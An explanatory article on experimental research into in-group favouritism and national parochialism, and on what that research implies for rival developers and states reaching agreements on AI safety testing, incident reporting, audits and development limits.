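# In-group favouritism and agreement on AI safety between developers, states and publics

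## What is in-group favouritism, and what would agreement on AI safety ask of rival groups?

In-group favouritism is the tendency to treat, trust or judge members of one's own group better than outsiders. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades, both in nations and in groups that experimenters had created minutes earlier by handing out labels. It matters for AI safety because many of the dangers that developers and governments discuss cross national and company boundaries, so competing groups would have to agree on shared rules. If people discount outsiders' offers and promises, agreement will be harder to reach than the parties' interests alone would make it.

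An in-group is a group that a person counts as their own, and an out-group is one that they count as other. For a football supporter, the in-group might be her club's other supporters and the out-group the visiting club's supporters. Suppose she drives home after the match and passes strangers waiting in the rain for a bus. If she stops for a stranger in her own club's scarf but not for one with no scarf, she shows in-group favouritism. If she would stop for the stranger with no scarf but not for one in the visitors' colours, she shows out-group derogation, which means treating an outsider worse than a person whose group she does not know. She drives past the visiting supporter in both cases, so an observer must also see how she treats the stranger with no scarf to tell which of the two is at work.

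Abbink and Harris (2019), in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, built an experiment around that third person. They ran it at two universities in Bangkok in November 2010, when two rival movements, the Red Shirts and the Yellow Shirts, divided Thai politics and many students backed neither. Each of 466 participants decided how to split 15,000 baht (about $500, almost three times the average monthly salary) among roughly 20 Reds, 20 Yellows, 20 neutrals and themselves. The experimenters then drew one decision at random and paid it out. They defined favouritism as giving more to one's own camp than to the neutrals, and discrimination as giving less to the rival camp than to the neutrals. Reds and Yellows showed both. In other sessions, the experimenters replaced the political names with "group A" and "group B". This made them close to what psychologists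 call minimal groups, which are based on a trivial or random label and have no history or contact among members. In these sessions, participants still favoured their own group a little but did not discriminate against the other.

The distinction between favouring one's own group and derogating another matters for bargaining. A person who merely prefers her own side can accept a deal that leaves both sides better off. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review, describes a form of derogation in which a person feels worse off when an out-group's welfare rises. Someone with that preference can reject such a deal because the other side also gains from it.

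### A game with ten units

Measuring favouritism takes a situation in which helping someone costs something. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, used a simple one with 18,411 participants. Two players each receive 10 units of money. Each decides how many to keep and how many to give to the other, and the experimenters double every unit that a player gives. If player A gives *a* units and player B gives *b*, A ends with 10 − *a* + 2*b*. The extreme choices lead to these results:

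| | B gives all 10 | B gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives all 10** | A has 20, B has 20 | A has 0, B has 30 |
| **A gives nothing** | A has 30, B has 0 | A has 10, B has 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If B gives everything, A gets 20 units by giving and 30 by keeping. If B gives nothing, A gets 0 by giving and 10 by keeping. Keeping earns A 10 more units in both cases, so if she cares only about her own money, she will keep it whatever she expects B to do. Two such players end up with 10 each, when they could have had 20 each by giving.

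Most people do not play like that. Participants across the 42 nations gave away about 41% of their units on average. Each made 12 decisions, each with a new partner. They were told that the partner came from their own nation or from a particular other nation, or were told nothing about the partner's nationality. The payoffs were always the same, so any systematic difference in giving must come from how the nationality label affected what participants wanted or expected.

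Whether a player gives depends partly on her wishes for her partner. A gift of one unit brings the partner two, so giving makes sense to anyone who values a unit in the partner's hands at more than half a unit in her own. A player who sets that value at 0.6 for a compatriot and 0.4 for a foreigner will give the compatriot everything and the foreigner nothing, although her feelings about the two are not far apart. Real players shift their giving more gradually as that value changes. Expectations also matter, because many people are willing to give if they think the partner will too. For them the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, since their best choice depends on what they expect the partner to do.

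In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate, but only if the other is likely enough to do so too. For example, two people moving a wardrobe are each glad to lift if the other does. Neither gains anything by leaving the other to lift alone, but whoever lifts alone hurts his back, so doubt about the other can stop them both. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by adding a penalty, while in an assurance game it can be enough to change what each player believes about the other. Unfounded distrust of outsiders is especially wasteful here because it can block a bargain that both sides want.

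*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the safety of frontier AI, the most capable current models. It draws a comparison with climate experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophic threshold. When the players are unsure where the threshold lies or what happens beyond it, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate, because each expects less of the others. Whether rival AI developers face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what one of them would gain by breaking a rule that the others kept. If a short lead is worth a great deal, goodwill alone will not keep developers to the rule.

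Cohen's *d* allows comparison of results from experiments that use different games and scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores. If people give compatriots 4.5 units on average and everyone else 4, and the standard deviation is 2.5 units, then *d* is 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.2. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of about 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the gifts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen gift to a compatriot is larger than a randomly chosen gift to someone else about 56 times in 100 when *d* is 0.2, and about 64 times in 100 when it is 0.5. Romano and colleagues found an overall *d* of 0.22 for national parochialism, which is in-group favouritism along national lines.

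### What an agreement on AI safety contains

A safety agreement can be any shared commitment on AI risk, from a common way of testing models to a binding limit on building them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties adopt the same aim and pursue it independently, from collaboration, where they do the work together. Ministers from 27 nations and the European Union coordinated when they signed a statement of shared intent in Seoul in 2024. The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise. Collaboration generally requires more trust because it gives each side some access to the other's people and systems.

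Two texts from the autumn of 2026 show what is now being proposed. In September, 22 political leaders and ministers, including those of Norway, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, signed a short appeal on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 9 November, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, though its list of signatories and its wording were still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, while the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later on Government.nl, lists nine of each. The Dutch version also includes verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement) among the matters that need immediate results, but the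 Canadian version omits it from that passage.

The September signatories want mandatory testing before a company releases a model, by evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. A developer would have to disclose what its model can do and hold back a finished product until the results arrive, while a competitor may already be selling. The Paris signatories add that they will publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format, so that the public and rivals can compare models.

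Incident alerts require a more awkward kind of disclosure. The party with the most to report has just had something go wrong, and it has to speak up before it fully understands the failure. It also has to trust the recipient to repair a weakness and not exploit it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the parties first need a common definition of an incident and a rule on who tells whom about what. The Paris signatories left these points unsettled. They see value in companies and governments sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control over AI, but they agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for doing so would help.

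Outside audits require a party to accept somebody else's judgement of its work. The developers in Paris promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to the developer's discretion. An auditor who looks neutral to people in one country or industry may look partisan to those in another. Inspection can also reveal more than its purpose requires. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors who enter a data centre to confirm how much computing power it holds could learn about the vulnerabilities of the hardware and the security systems around it. The Open Skies Treaty, an arms control agreement, offers a partial answer. Members may fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knows in advance how much the other will see.

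Limits on development require the most of rival groups, because a party that keeps them gives up something it could have built. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which has more than 300 prominent supporters, urges governments to agree on international red lines against unacceptable risks. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* and wants countries to ban AI that far surpasses human abilities. The Paris text contains no such limits. Developers there promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their own models, including during training, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared risk limits. They also set no common point at which anyone must use those mechanisms. Limits depend more on verification than the other items do, because a company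 that stops alone may simply lose its place to one that continues, whereas a company that tests its models carefully gets some benefit whatever others do.

### The lines between groups, and the conflicts that would exist without them

People who would have to accept such terms may divide by company, nation or political party, or into developers and the public. The Paris list shows divisions by company and by nation. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not. The United States and China did not sign either, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. A missing signature is weak evidence of favouritism, since a firm or government can have many reasons not to sign.

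Nationality can also be a legal boundary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, recounts how the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Thai students show that political party can divide people of one country, on the same two campuses. The boundary between developers and the public affects whistleblowers, to whom the Paris governments promised secure and confidential channels. An employee who uses one takes company information to people whom colleagues may regard as outsiders. The governments also promised protection from retaliation, which suggests that they expect some colleagues or employers to resent this.

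These groups overlap. An engineer at an American laboratory belongs to the same nation as the officials who regulate her and the same profession as researchers in Beijing. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, Bucknall and colleagues note, even though their governments have cooperated far less on AI. So it is not obvious in advance which group a person will have in mind when considering a proposal. The experiments also differ from real negotiations because they measure individuals, whereas companies and states act through representatives who answer to somebody else.

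Even without in-group favouritism, the parties would have reasons to refuse. Mengesha stresses that many safety measures benefit society broadly, while the costs fall on the firms that slow down, narrow their products or keep spare capacity for emergencies. Each firm is therefore tempted to leave these measures to others. Firms also have a selfish reason to resist precise commitments, because vague ones preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. For states, Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers in joint safety research with a rival: it may advance dangerous capabilities, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw in a shared system. A government could turn inspectors away because of such dangers even if it thought no worse of foreigners than of its own citizens.

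In-group favouritism may make safety agreements harder to reach than these real conflicts of interest alone would. A clean test of how much harder would copy the ten-unit game, offering a party the same terms, the same means of checking and a partner with the same record, and changing only the name of the partner's group. If the party's answer changed, favouritism would be the likely reason. Negotiators cannot run that comparison, because real rivals also differ in their history, capabilities and interests. In the talks between the United States and China, each side can cite grounds for caution that have nothing to do with bias. Experimenters can change the group name alone, but even the 15,000 baht in Bangkok, a large sum for a student, is little beside what companies and states stand to win or lose.

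## How strong is the tendency, and how well established?

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to find the minimum conditions under which people favour their own group, so he removed the usual sources of division, such as quarrels over resources, clashing beliefs and past dealings. In *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970), he concluded that sorting people into groups was apparently enough by itself. Later researchers have mostly confirmed this favouritism, and measurements in dozens of countries have found it modest on average. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether groups are needed to produce it at all.

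### Tajfel's payoff tables

Tajfel's first participants were 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a single school, who took part in groups of eight, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. In one version the boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, and in another they chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports that the experimenters then told each boy in private that he was, say, an overestimator or a member of the Klee group. They said the label came from his answers but had assigned it at random. The boys did not know who else was in their group.

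Each boy then divided points, which he believed would be turned into pay, between two other boys. He knew which group each recipient belonged to but not who he was. He never gave points to himself, as the textbook account by Lumen Learning explains, so greed could not affect his choice. He had to pick one column from a table of possible splits. Here are five columns from a table of this kind, for a case with one recipient from each group:

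| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boy in the chooser's group** | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| **Boy in the other group** | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| **Total** | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| **Own group's lead** | +6 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

Column E pays the chooser's own group the most and also has the highest total. Each step to the left takes 3 points from the insider and 6 from the outsider. A boy who stops at C may simply like equal pay, but fairness cannot explain a choice further left. At B the insider gets 9 points less than at E, and the only gain is a 3-point lead over the outsider.

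The boys in Tajfel's experiments consistently favoured their own group, and some of their choices gave a member of their own group fewer points in order to widen the lead over an outsider. A negotiator with the same preference would reject a safety agreement that made both sides safer but helped the rival more.

### The average across many experiments

Because giving cost the boys nothing, the tables cannot show how much people will sacrifice for their group. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 212 experiments in which people decided whether to give up something of their own to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, with an overall Cohen's *d* of 0.32.

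The effect size depended on the game. It was 0.19 in games where the players' outcomes did not depend on each other, such as the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other receives a share. It was 0.42 in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's result depends on what both do. The difference may arise partly because players expect members of their own group to cooperate in return.

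Even at the larger figure, a *d* of 0.42, the curves for gifts to insiders and gifts to outsiders share about 83% of their area, if each is a bell curve. The average gift to an insider is larger than about 66% of the gifts to outsiders, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism. For a *d* of 0.19, the overlap is about 92%. An observer who knew only that two players belonged to the same group could say little about how much one would give the other.

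An agreement on AI safety is more like a social dilemma than a dictator game, because each party's safety depends partly on what the others do. So 0.42 is the more relevant of the two figures.

Studies that ask people what they think of a group can produce higher estimates of favouritism. In *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?*, Fischer and Derham (2016) pooled 269 samples (21,266 participants) from 18 societies. Their averages convert to a *d* of about 0.46 for Britain and 0.95 for the United States. But they combined divisions of money with ratings and recognition tasks, and people give up nothing by praising their own group. They also left out experimental conditions designed to weaken the bias. More than half of their samples came from Britain and the United States, while Japan, Portugal and Sweden contributed two each. The cooperation experiments are a better guide to what people will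 do when they have to give something up to favour their group.

### Compatriots and foreigners in 42 nations

Romano and colleagues recruited the players of their ten-unit game from online panels in December 2018, selecting them to reflect each nation's mix of age, gender and income. Each participant made 12 decisions, four involving a compatriot, four a foreigner and four a person of unstated nationality. The researchers kept half the decisions private and published the other half online under pseudonyms. Publication made people more generous but did not change how much they favoured compatriots.

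Their overall *d* of 0.22 compares gifts to compatriots with gifts to everyone else. Participants gave compatriots more in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would plausibly produce, in 39 of them. The results for seven nations, including the highest and lowest, look like this:

| Nation | Participants | Average share given | Cohen's *d* |
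|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 435 | 47% | 0.44 |
| Canada | 379 | 45% | 0.40 |
| China | 393 | 36% | 0.38 |
| United States | 378 | 48% | 0.23 |
| India | 834 | 37% | 0.20 |
| United Kingdom | 433 | 43% | 0.17 |
| Peru | 393 | 44% | 0.05 |

The gap between China and the United States is weak evidence that the two countries differ. With fewer than 400 people in each, both figures have a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, and two nations picked from a list of 42 will fairly often differ by as much as these two do. Canada's figure is as high as China's. The study also provides little evidence about how Americans and Chinese treat each other. Romano and colleagues drew the foreign partners from 16 nations, which did not include mainland China, so no American in the experiment knowingly decided how much to give a partner from there. Chinese participants could be paired with Americans,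 but their score averages over all their foreign partners, who could also be Swedes, Kenyans or Panamanians.

The gap in units is harder to pin down than the *d*. The researchers' regression puts the effect of having a compatriot as partner at 0.29, but what that means in units depends on how they coded the comparison. If one step on their scale covers the whole distance between compatriots and everyone else, compatriots received 0.29 units more. If they used the weights 2, −1 and −1, another common choice, the distance is three steps and the gap is 0.87 units. As a rough check, the standard deviation of the gifts in a pilot study was 3.42 units, and multiplying that by the *d* of 0.22 gives about 0.75, which is nearer the upper figure. Each unit stood for two and a half minutes' work at the nation's average wage, so favouring a compatriot was worth between about 45 seconds' and a little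 over two minutes' pay.

In most nations the money was hypothetical. To find out whether this mattered, Romano and colleagues randomly assigned about 800 participants in each of Brazil, India and Poland either to play for real money or to make hypothetical choices. Real payment did not significantly change the overall level of giving (*p* = 0.12) or the preference for compatriots (*p* = 0.74). The 2014 meta-analysis had also found that favouritism was equally strong with real and hypothetical stakes. This is good evidence that people did not favour compatriots merely because doing so cost them nothing. But the ten units were worth only 25 minutes' pay, so the test compares no stakes with low stakes.

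National parochialism varied far more within nations (standard deviation 1.25) than between them (0.13), so a person's nation accounts for only about 1% of the total variance. If individual preferences follow a bell curve with the within-nation spread and an average of 0.29, about four people in ten would give compatriots no more than they give others. The true share may be lower, because each person made decisions about only four compatriots and some of the spread could be noise. Men favoured compatriots very slightly more than women did, and educated people very slightly less than others. For this bias, the choice of individual negotiators may therefore matter more than their nationality.

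Romano and colleagues also found that a nation's parochialism was not predicted by any of the national features they tested, such as the rule of law, effective government, religiosity and a history of infectious disease. They point out that earlier studies in less industrialised societies had found larger differences between places. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025) is a recent example. It used economic games and interviews with Afrocolombian and Emberá residents of two communities in Colombia, and found that favouritism varied considerably between the communities and among people within each. Where favouritism appeared, it seemed to follow beliefs about which group was poorer rather than group identity as such.

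### Unequal treatment without groups

All of these experiments share a possible flaw. When an experimenter tells a boy that he is in the Klee group and the recipient is in the Kandinsky group, the boy learns both that they belong to different groups and that they, as individuals, chose different paintings. In *Group bias and discrimination*, a talk on his work with Eliane Deschrijver, Ramsey calls this a confound, because the two possible causes always vary together and the experiment cannot separate them.

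*Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (Deschrijver and Ramsey, 2025) reports seven experiments, with more than 1,400 people in Britain, that tried to separate the effect of belonging to a group from the effect of matching another person. Deschrijver and Ramsey registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the data. The first four experiments kept Tajfel's dots, paintings, coin tosses and payoff tables but removed the groups. Participants learned only whether another person's answer or coin matched their own. They still divided the money unequally, in a pattern Ramsey describes as qualitatively similar to the classic one. One of these experiments randomly assigned 476 people to this version or the traditional one with groups, using the coin toss in both.

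The last three experiments did not use the tables. Each participant was paired with the same person throughout. In each round, the participant judged some dots, picked a painting or tossed a coin, saw the other person's result, and then decided how much money that person should get. On average, participants gave 43.1% more after a match than after a mismatch. Ramsey (2025), in *Heads vs tails*, notes that earlier, smaller studies had found that a coin toss without groups was too weak to have this effect. Those studies had helped to convince psychologists that dividing people into groups was essential.

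The new experiments cast doubt on the standard explanation of Tajfel's results. Social identity theory, which holds that people favour their group because its standing is part of how they see themselves, drew much of its early support from the belief that a group label alone caused the favouritism. If a mismatched coin is enough to cause it, no minimal group experiment can support that belief unless it also controls for differences between individuals. The same doubt applies to the experiments with artificial groups in the 2014 meta-analysis.

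Tajfel's boys did favour boys with their own label, and participants in 42 nations did give more to compatriots, whatever the explanation. Compatriots also resemble the giver in at least one respect, so similarity may explain part of national parochialism too. Psychologists at the University of Cologne reported in November 2025, from a study of 25 nations, that people shared more with foreigners whose nations they saw as similar to their own. A forecast of whether an American official will discount a Chinese proposal depends little on whether the official reacts to an out-group or to a person who is different, but the distinction would matter a good deal to anyone trying to reduce the bias.

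The coin tosses also do not show that groups add nothing. The 43.1% cannot be compared with the *d* of 0.42 or 0.22, because it is a ratio and because the participants were handing out money that was not theirs. Ramsey says that he and Deschrijver do not think groups and social identity are unimportant, or that individual differences explain everything.

### What replications add

Older minimal group studies offer some evidence that groups matter in their own right. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed 84 experiments from 1970 to 2015 to find what made the bias stronger. One of the most consistent factors was how closely people identified with their group. Participants discriminated more when they had chosen the group or when its members would share the same fate. Thinking about loyalty or competition also increased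 discrimination, and thinking about equality reduced it.

These findings are hard to explain with a theory based only on matching individuals, since a shared fate does not make one person's answer any more like another's. However, emphasising a group may simply draw attention to a difference people would otherwise overlook, and one of the reviewed experiments found less discrimination when the out-group seemed more similar. Pechar and Kranton also scored each study by whether a factor had an effect, not by how large it was. They included only journal articles, and journals tend to prefer positive results.

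A newer experiment, *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025), avoids some of these weaknesses. It was preregistered and paid its 1,850 participants according to their choices. A colour-identification task sorted them into two teams. In 58 decisions, each participant could take the larger payoff or accept a little less so that another player received much more. The odds of making the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player was a teammate. At that ratio, someone who was generous to outsiders one time in five would be generous to teammates slightly more than half the time.

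This effect is far stronger than the averages from earlier work, and the procedure may explain some of the difference. Participants had already competed against a member of the other team for a bonus, which created a small conflict between the sides before the decisions began. The label was also on the screen at every choice. Favouritism appeared in all 20 countries, although the researchers had to pool the smallest samples by region. Its size varied substantially and was greater where government was less effective. Romano and colleagues had looked for that link with real nations and not found it. Both studies found widespread favouritism, but only this one found that it differed much between societies.

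Deschrijver and Ramsey's objection still applies to this experiment because its team labels were based on individual answers. The experiment confirms that people treat others differently after a trivial division, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off, but it does not show that the division into teams is the cause. Deschrijver and Ramsey's comparison of the two coin-toss versions addresses the question more directly, but it was only one experiment in one country.

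Other replications support the basic effect but weaken claims that psychologists had built on it. *Is there prejudice from thin air?* repeated an experiment in which anger, but not sadness, had produced automatic bias against a newly invented out-group. The replication did not reproduce the effect of anger, but participants still openly rated their own group more highly. *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes* (Straka, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) found the minimal group effect in a racially diverse sample of American children as a whole. When racial groups were analysed separately, the effect appeared clearly among White children and not among Black children, though a direct comparison found no significant difference between the groups.

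A more basic objection is that the laboratory experiments gave participants very little information. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology came to portray human nature, points out that Tajfel's participants could not consider merit, need or past dealings, as people normally do when they share things out. The table they were given emphasised the contrast between groups, and they may have guessed what the experimenter wanted. In the coin-toss experiments, the match or mismatch was all that participants knew about the other person, and Romano and colleagues' players knew at most their partner's nationality. An official weighing a rival's proposal on AI testing has the text, the rival's record and expert advice. That information could outweigh a small bias, or the bias could affect how the official interprets it.

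There is so far little evidence that the laboratory effect predicts how people treat real groups. Straka and colleagues found no relationship between a child's bias towards an invented group and the same child's racial preferences. *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real-and minimal-group biases* (Yang, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) sets out a much larger test, with more than 200 participants in each of over 50 nations. The researchers plan to compare each person's bias towards a minimal group with the same person's bias towards a compatriot and a first cousin. If these biases are unrelated, evidence about actual compatriots and foreigners will be a much better guide to relations between states than minimal-group experiments.

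## Why do people favour their own group, and does it make them hostile to outsiders?

Two theories are the main explanations for in-group favouritism. Social identity theory attributes it to people's attachment to their group and concern for its standing, while bounded generalised reciprocity attributes it to what people expect from fellow members. Experiments mostly support the reciprocity theory, with one exception. They also show that people who favour their own group seldom pay to harm another group, and that in some contests people compete harder against compatriots than against foreigners.

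### Attachment or expected return

Suppose a Norwegian on holiday in Lisbon sees a stranger whose card has failed at a ticket machine. She notices his Norwegian passport and buys him a ticket. According to social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, she helps because he is one of her own people. Part of her self-esteem depends on how Norwegians compare with others, so she wants Norwegians to do well, and seeing others do badly could satisfy her too.

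Bounded generalised reciprocity is the theory that people favour insiders because they expect cooperation mainly within their group and value their reputation there. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues, who developed it in the 1990s, argued that people have long relied on groups in which someone who helps one member can expect help from another, and someone who cheats loses their reputation and perhaps their membership. People therefore treat a shared label as a sign that members will help each other in this way. On this account, the tourist buys the ticket because she assumes that Norwegians abroad look after each other, and she does not want to be known for failing to help.

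*Group formation and the evolution of human social organization* (De Dreu, Gross and Romano, 2023) argues that identification with a group probably results from cooperation. Strangers who exchange favours come to prefer one another as partners, then develop shared customs and loyalty.

The theories make different predictions if the man at the machine cannot tell that the tourist is Norwegian. Under social identity theory, she helps out of attachment to her group, so this makes no difference. Under reciprocity theory, she helps because compatriots repay one another, so she has much less reason to help a man who will not recognise her as one. Social identity theory implies that the people most attached to their group should favour it most and should like options that widen its lead over other groups. Reciprocity theory implies that people should treat outsiders much as they treat strangers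 of unknown group, because they expect repayment from neither, and it gives them no reason to spend money on harming either.

### What the tests found

Experimenters can recreate the tourist's situation by controlling what each person knows about the other's group. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment by Jin and Yamagishi in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their own group. Some players knew that their partner was also aware of the shared membership, while others believed that only they knew. Players cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders only when the knowledge was mutual. The 2014 meta-analysis *In-group favoritism in cooperation* found that favouritism was stronger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did.

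The meta-analysis also found more favouritism when players moved at the same time than when they moved in turn, which fits the reciprocity theory too. Players who move at the same time have few clues besides the group label to what the other will do. When they move in turn, the second player has seen the first player's choice, and the first knows that the second can respond in kind. Attachment to a group, by contrast, should not depend on the order of moves. Favouritism is also weaker in dictator games, where the recipient cannot repay the giver. This fits the reciprocity theory as well, although social identity theory can explain the small effect that remains.

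In November 2025, Imagawa and colleagues ran their own experiment, with 287 people in Japan, that removed the temptation to cheat. Participants who chose option B received 100 yen whatever their partner did. Those who chose option A received 200 yen if their partner also chose A, and nothing otherwise. A therefore paid better on average if the partner was more likely than not to choose it too. As in the assurance game, the main obstacle to cooperation was doubt about the partner. Yet 78% cooperated with a member of their own minimal group, 71% with a stranger and 66% with an outsider.

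Participants' predictions followed almost the same pattern: 81% expected an insider to cooperate, 71% a stranger and 67% an outsider. Those who expected more of insiders than of outsiders were far more likely to favour them. Differences in how generous each person was towards each group did not predict favouritism. However, participants made their predictions after choosing, so some may have fitted the prediction to the choice. Reciprocity theory does not explain why participants cooperated less with outsiders than with strangers. Imagawa and colleagues had not expected that gap and say it may have arisen by chance.

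An experiment by Misch, Paulus and Dunham offers better evidence that expectations cause favouritism, because it changed what participants expected. According to the review *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022), the experimenters led children and adults in the United States and Germany to expect to cooperate with members of the other minimal group and not with their own. This reduced the participants' bias towards their own group.

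In the 42-nation study by Romano and colleagues, participants did not favour compatriots significantly more when their decisions were published online than when they were private (*p* = 0.59). This is awkward for reciprocity theory, because people who favour insiders to protect their reputation should do so mainly when others can see.

This was a mild test of reputation, since the website identified each participant only by a nickname of two letters and two numbers. Publication still raised giving, so participants cared about being seen, and this concern was not limited to compatriots. Defenders of the theory can reply that people help insiders out of habit even when nobody is watching, which may be true but makes the theory harder to refute. De Dreu and colleagues also cite experiments in which people favoured insiders more when other insiders could observe them, so the evidence on this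 point is divided.

Romano, Balliet and Wu (2017), in *Unbounded indirect reciprocity*, had proposed that reputation works across group boundaries. Someone who expects to meet members of another group again has reason to keep a good reputation with them. The 42-nation result fits this idea better than it fits the original theory. The idea is also more encouraging for AI developers and governments, which deal with the same rivals year after year.

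The 42-nation study gave more support to the other half of the reciprocity theory, which concerns expectations. Participants expected more cooperation from compatriots than from others, and these expectations were associated with greater favouritism. The effect through expectations was 0.06, compared with a total effect of 0.29. If the two figures are on the same scale, expectations account for about a fifth of national parochialism. *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context* (Imada, Ito and colleagues, 2024) also found some evidence that expectations explain part of favouritism. Its participants cooperated most with people who shared two groups with them, less with people who shared one, and least with people who shared neither.

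So attachment to the group may well explain some of the rest. De Dreu also co-wrote the 2014 meta-analysis and several other works that favour reciprocity, so much of the case against social identity theory comes from one network of researchers.

The balance between the two motives matters for AI safety because evidence can change expectations. Suppose an official is wary of a foreign laboratory because she expects it to break its promise to report incidents. She may change her mind after seeing it report several. If she is wary because she wants her own country to stay ahead, the same reports will do little to persuade her.

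### Helping insiders and harming outsiders

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives an outsider nothing may dislike the outsider or may just want to keep the money. *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduced a game that separates these motives. Players in two small groups each receive some money, which they can keep or pay into either of two pools. One pool benefits every member of the player's own group. The other costs the player the same and benefits her group equally, but also takes money from every member of the other group. A player who only wants to help her own group therefore has no reason to choose the second pool.

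Players put almost all of what they contributed into the harmless pool. De Dreu and colleagues count more than 20 experiments with this game in the United States, Europe and the Middle East, in which players regularly paid to help their own group. They also paid to harm the other group, but less, and the amounts varied more between experiments.

In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) ran the game with groups that had a real history, namely fans of football clubs and supporters of political parties. Even these players were reluctant to harm the other side. The researchers then altered the game so that one pool helped only the player's own group and the other helped both groups. Players could now act on hostility by withholding help from the other group. In this version hostility played an important part, especially between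 groups with more enmity.

Rivals who fail to cooperate on AI safety will often be withholding help rather than attacking anyone. For example, a company might keep quiet about a weakness it has found in a common type of model, or a government might decline to join a testing exercise. People's reluctance to harm outsiders does little to prevent this kind of failure.

Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, added an option that the 2008 game lacked, which was to help everyone. They ran three experiments in Amsterdam, mostly with students, whom they divided at random into teams of four. In the first two experiments, each player had ten units to keep or give away. One unit had these effects, in euros:

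| Use of the unit | Player | Each teammate | Each member of the other team | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Help own team | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Help own team and harm the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| Help everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

In each of the three experiments, about 65% of participants gave more to their own team than to the common pool, and fewer than 20% did the reverse. Helping the team harmed the other side for some participants but not for others. In the first experiment, participants gave their team an average of 3.72 units when doing so was harmless and 2.75 when it harmed the other side. There was a similar drop in the second experiment. It came from participants who, in a separate test, had preferred to share equally with a stranger. More selfish participants gave their team about the same in both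 conditions.

Aaldering and colleagues treat this as evidence against social identity theory. Harming the other team widens the lead of a player's own team, so if the theory were right, players should have put more money into doing it. This is a strong objection, but the harmless option also puts a player's team ahead, by 50 cents per person. A player could be satisfied with that lead and unwilling to hurt anyone for a larger one.

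The table also suggests a more innocent reason for favouring the team. Helping one's own team harmlessly created as much value as helping everyone, so a player who wanted to do the most good had no reason to prefer the common pool. The third experiment removed this explanation by raising the return on the common pool, in one version to 40 cents for each of the eight players. A euro given to the common pool then created €3.20 in total, while a euro given harmlessly to the team still created €2. If all eight players gave their €10 to the common pool, each would finish with €32, compared with €20 if they all gave only to their own team.

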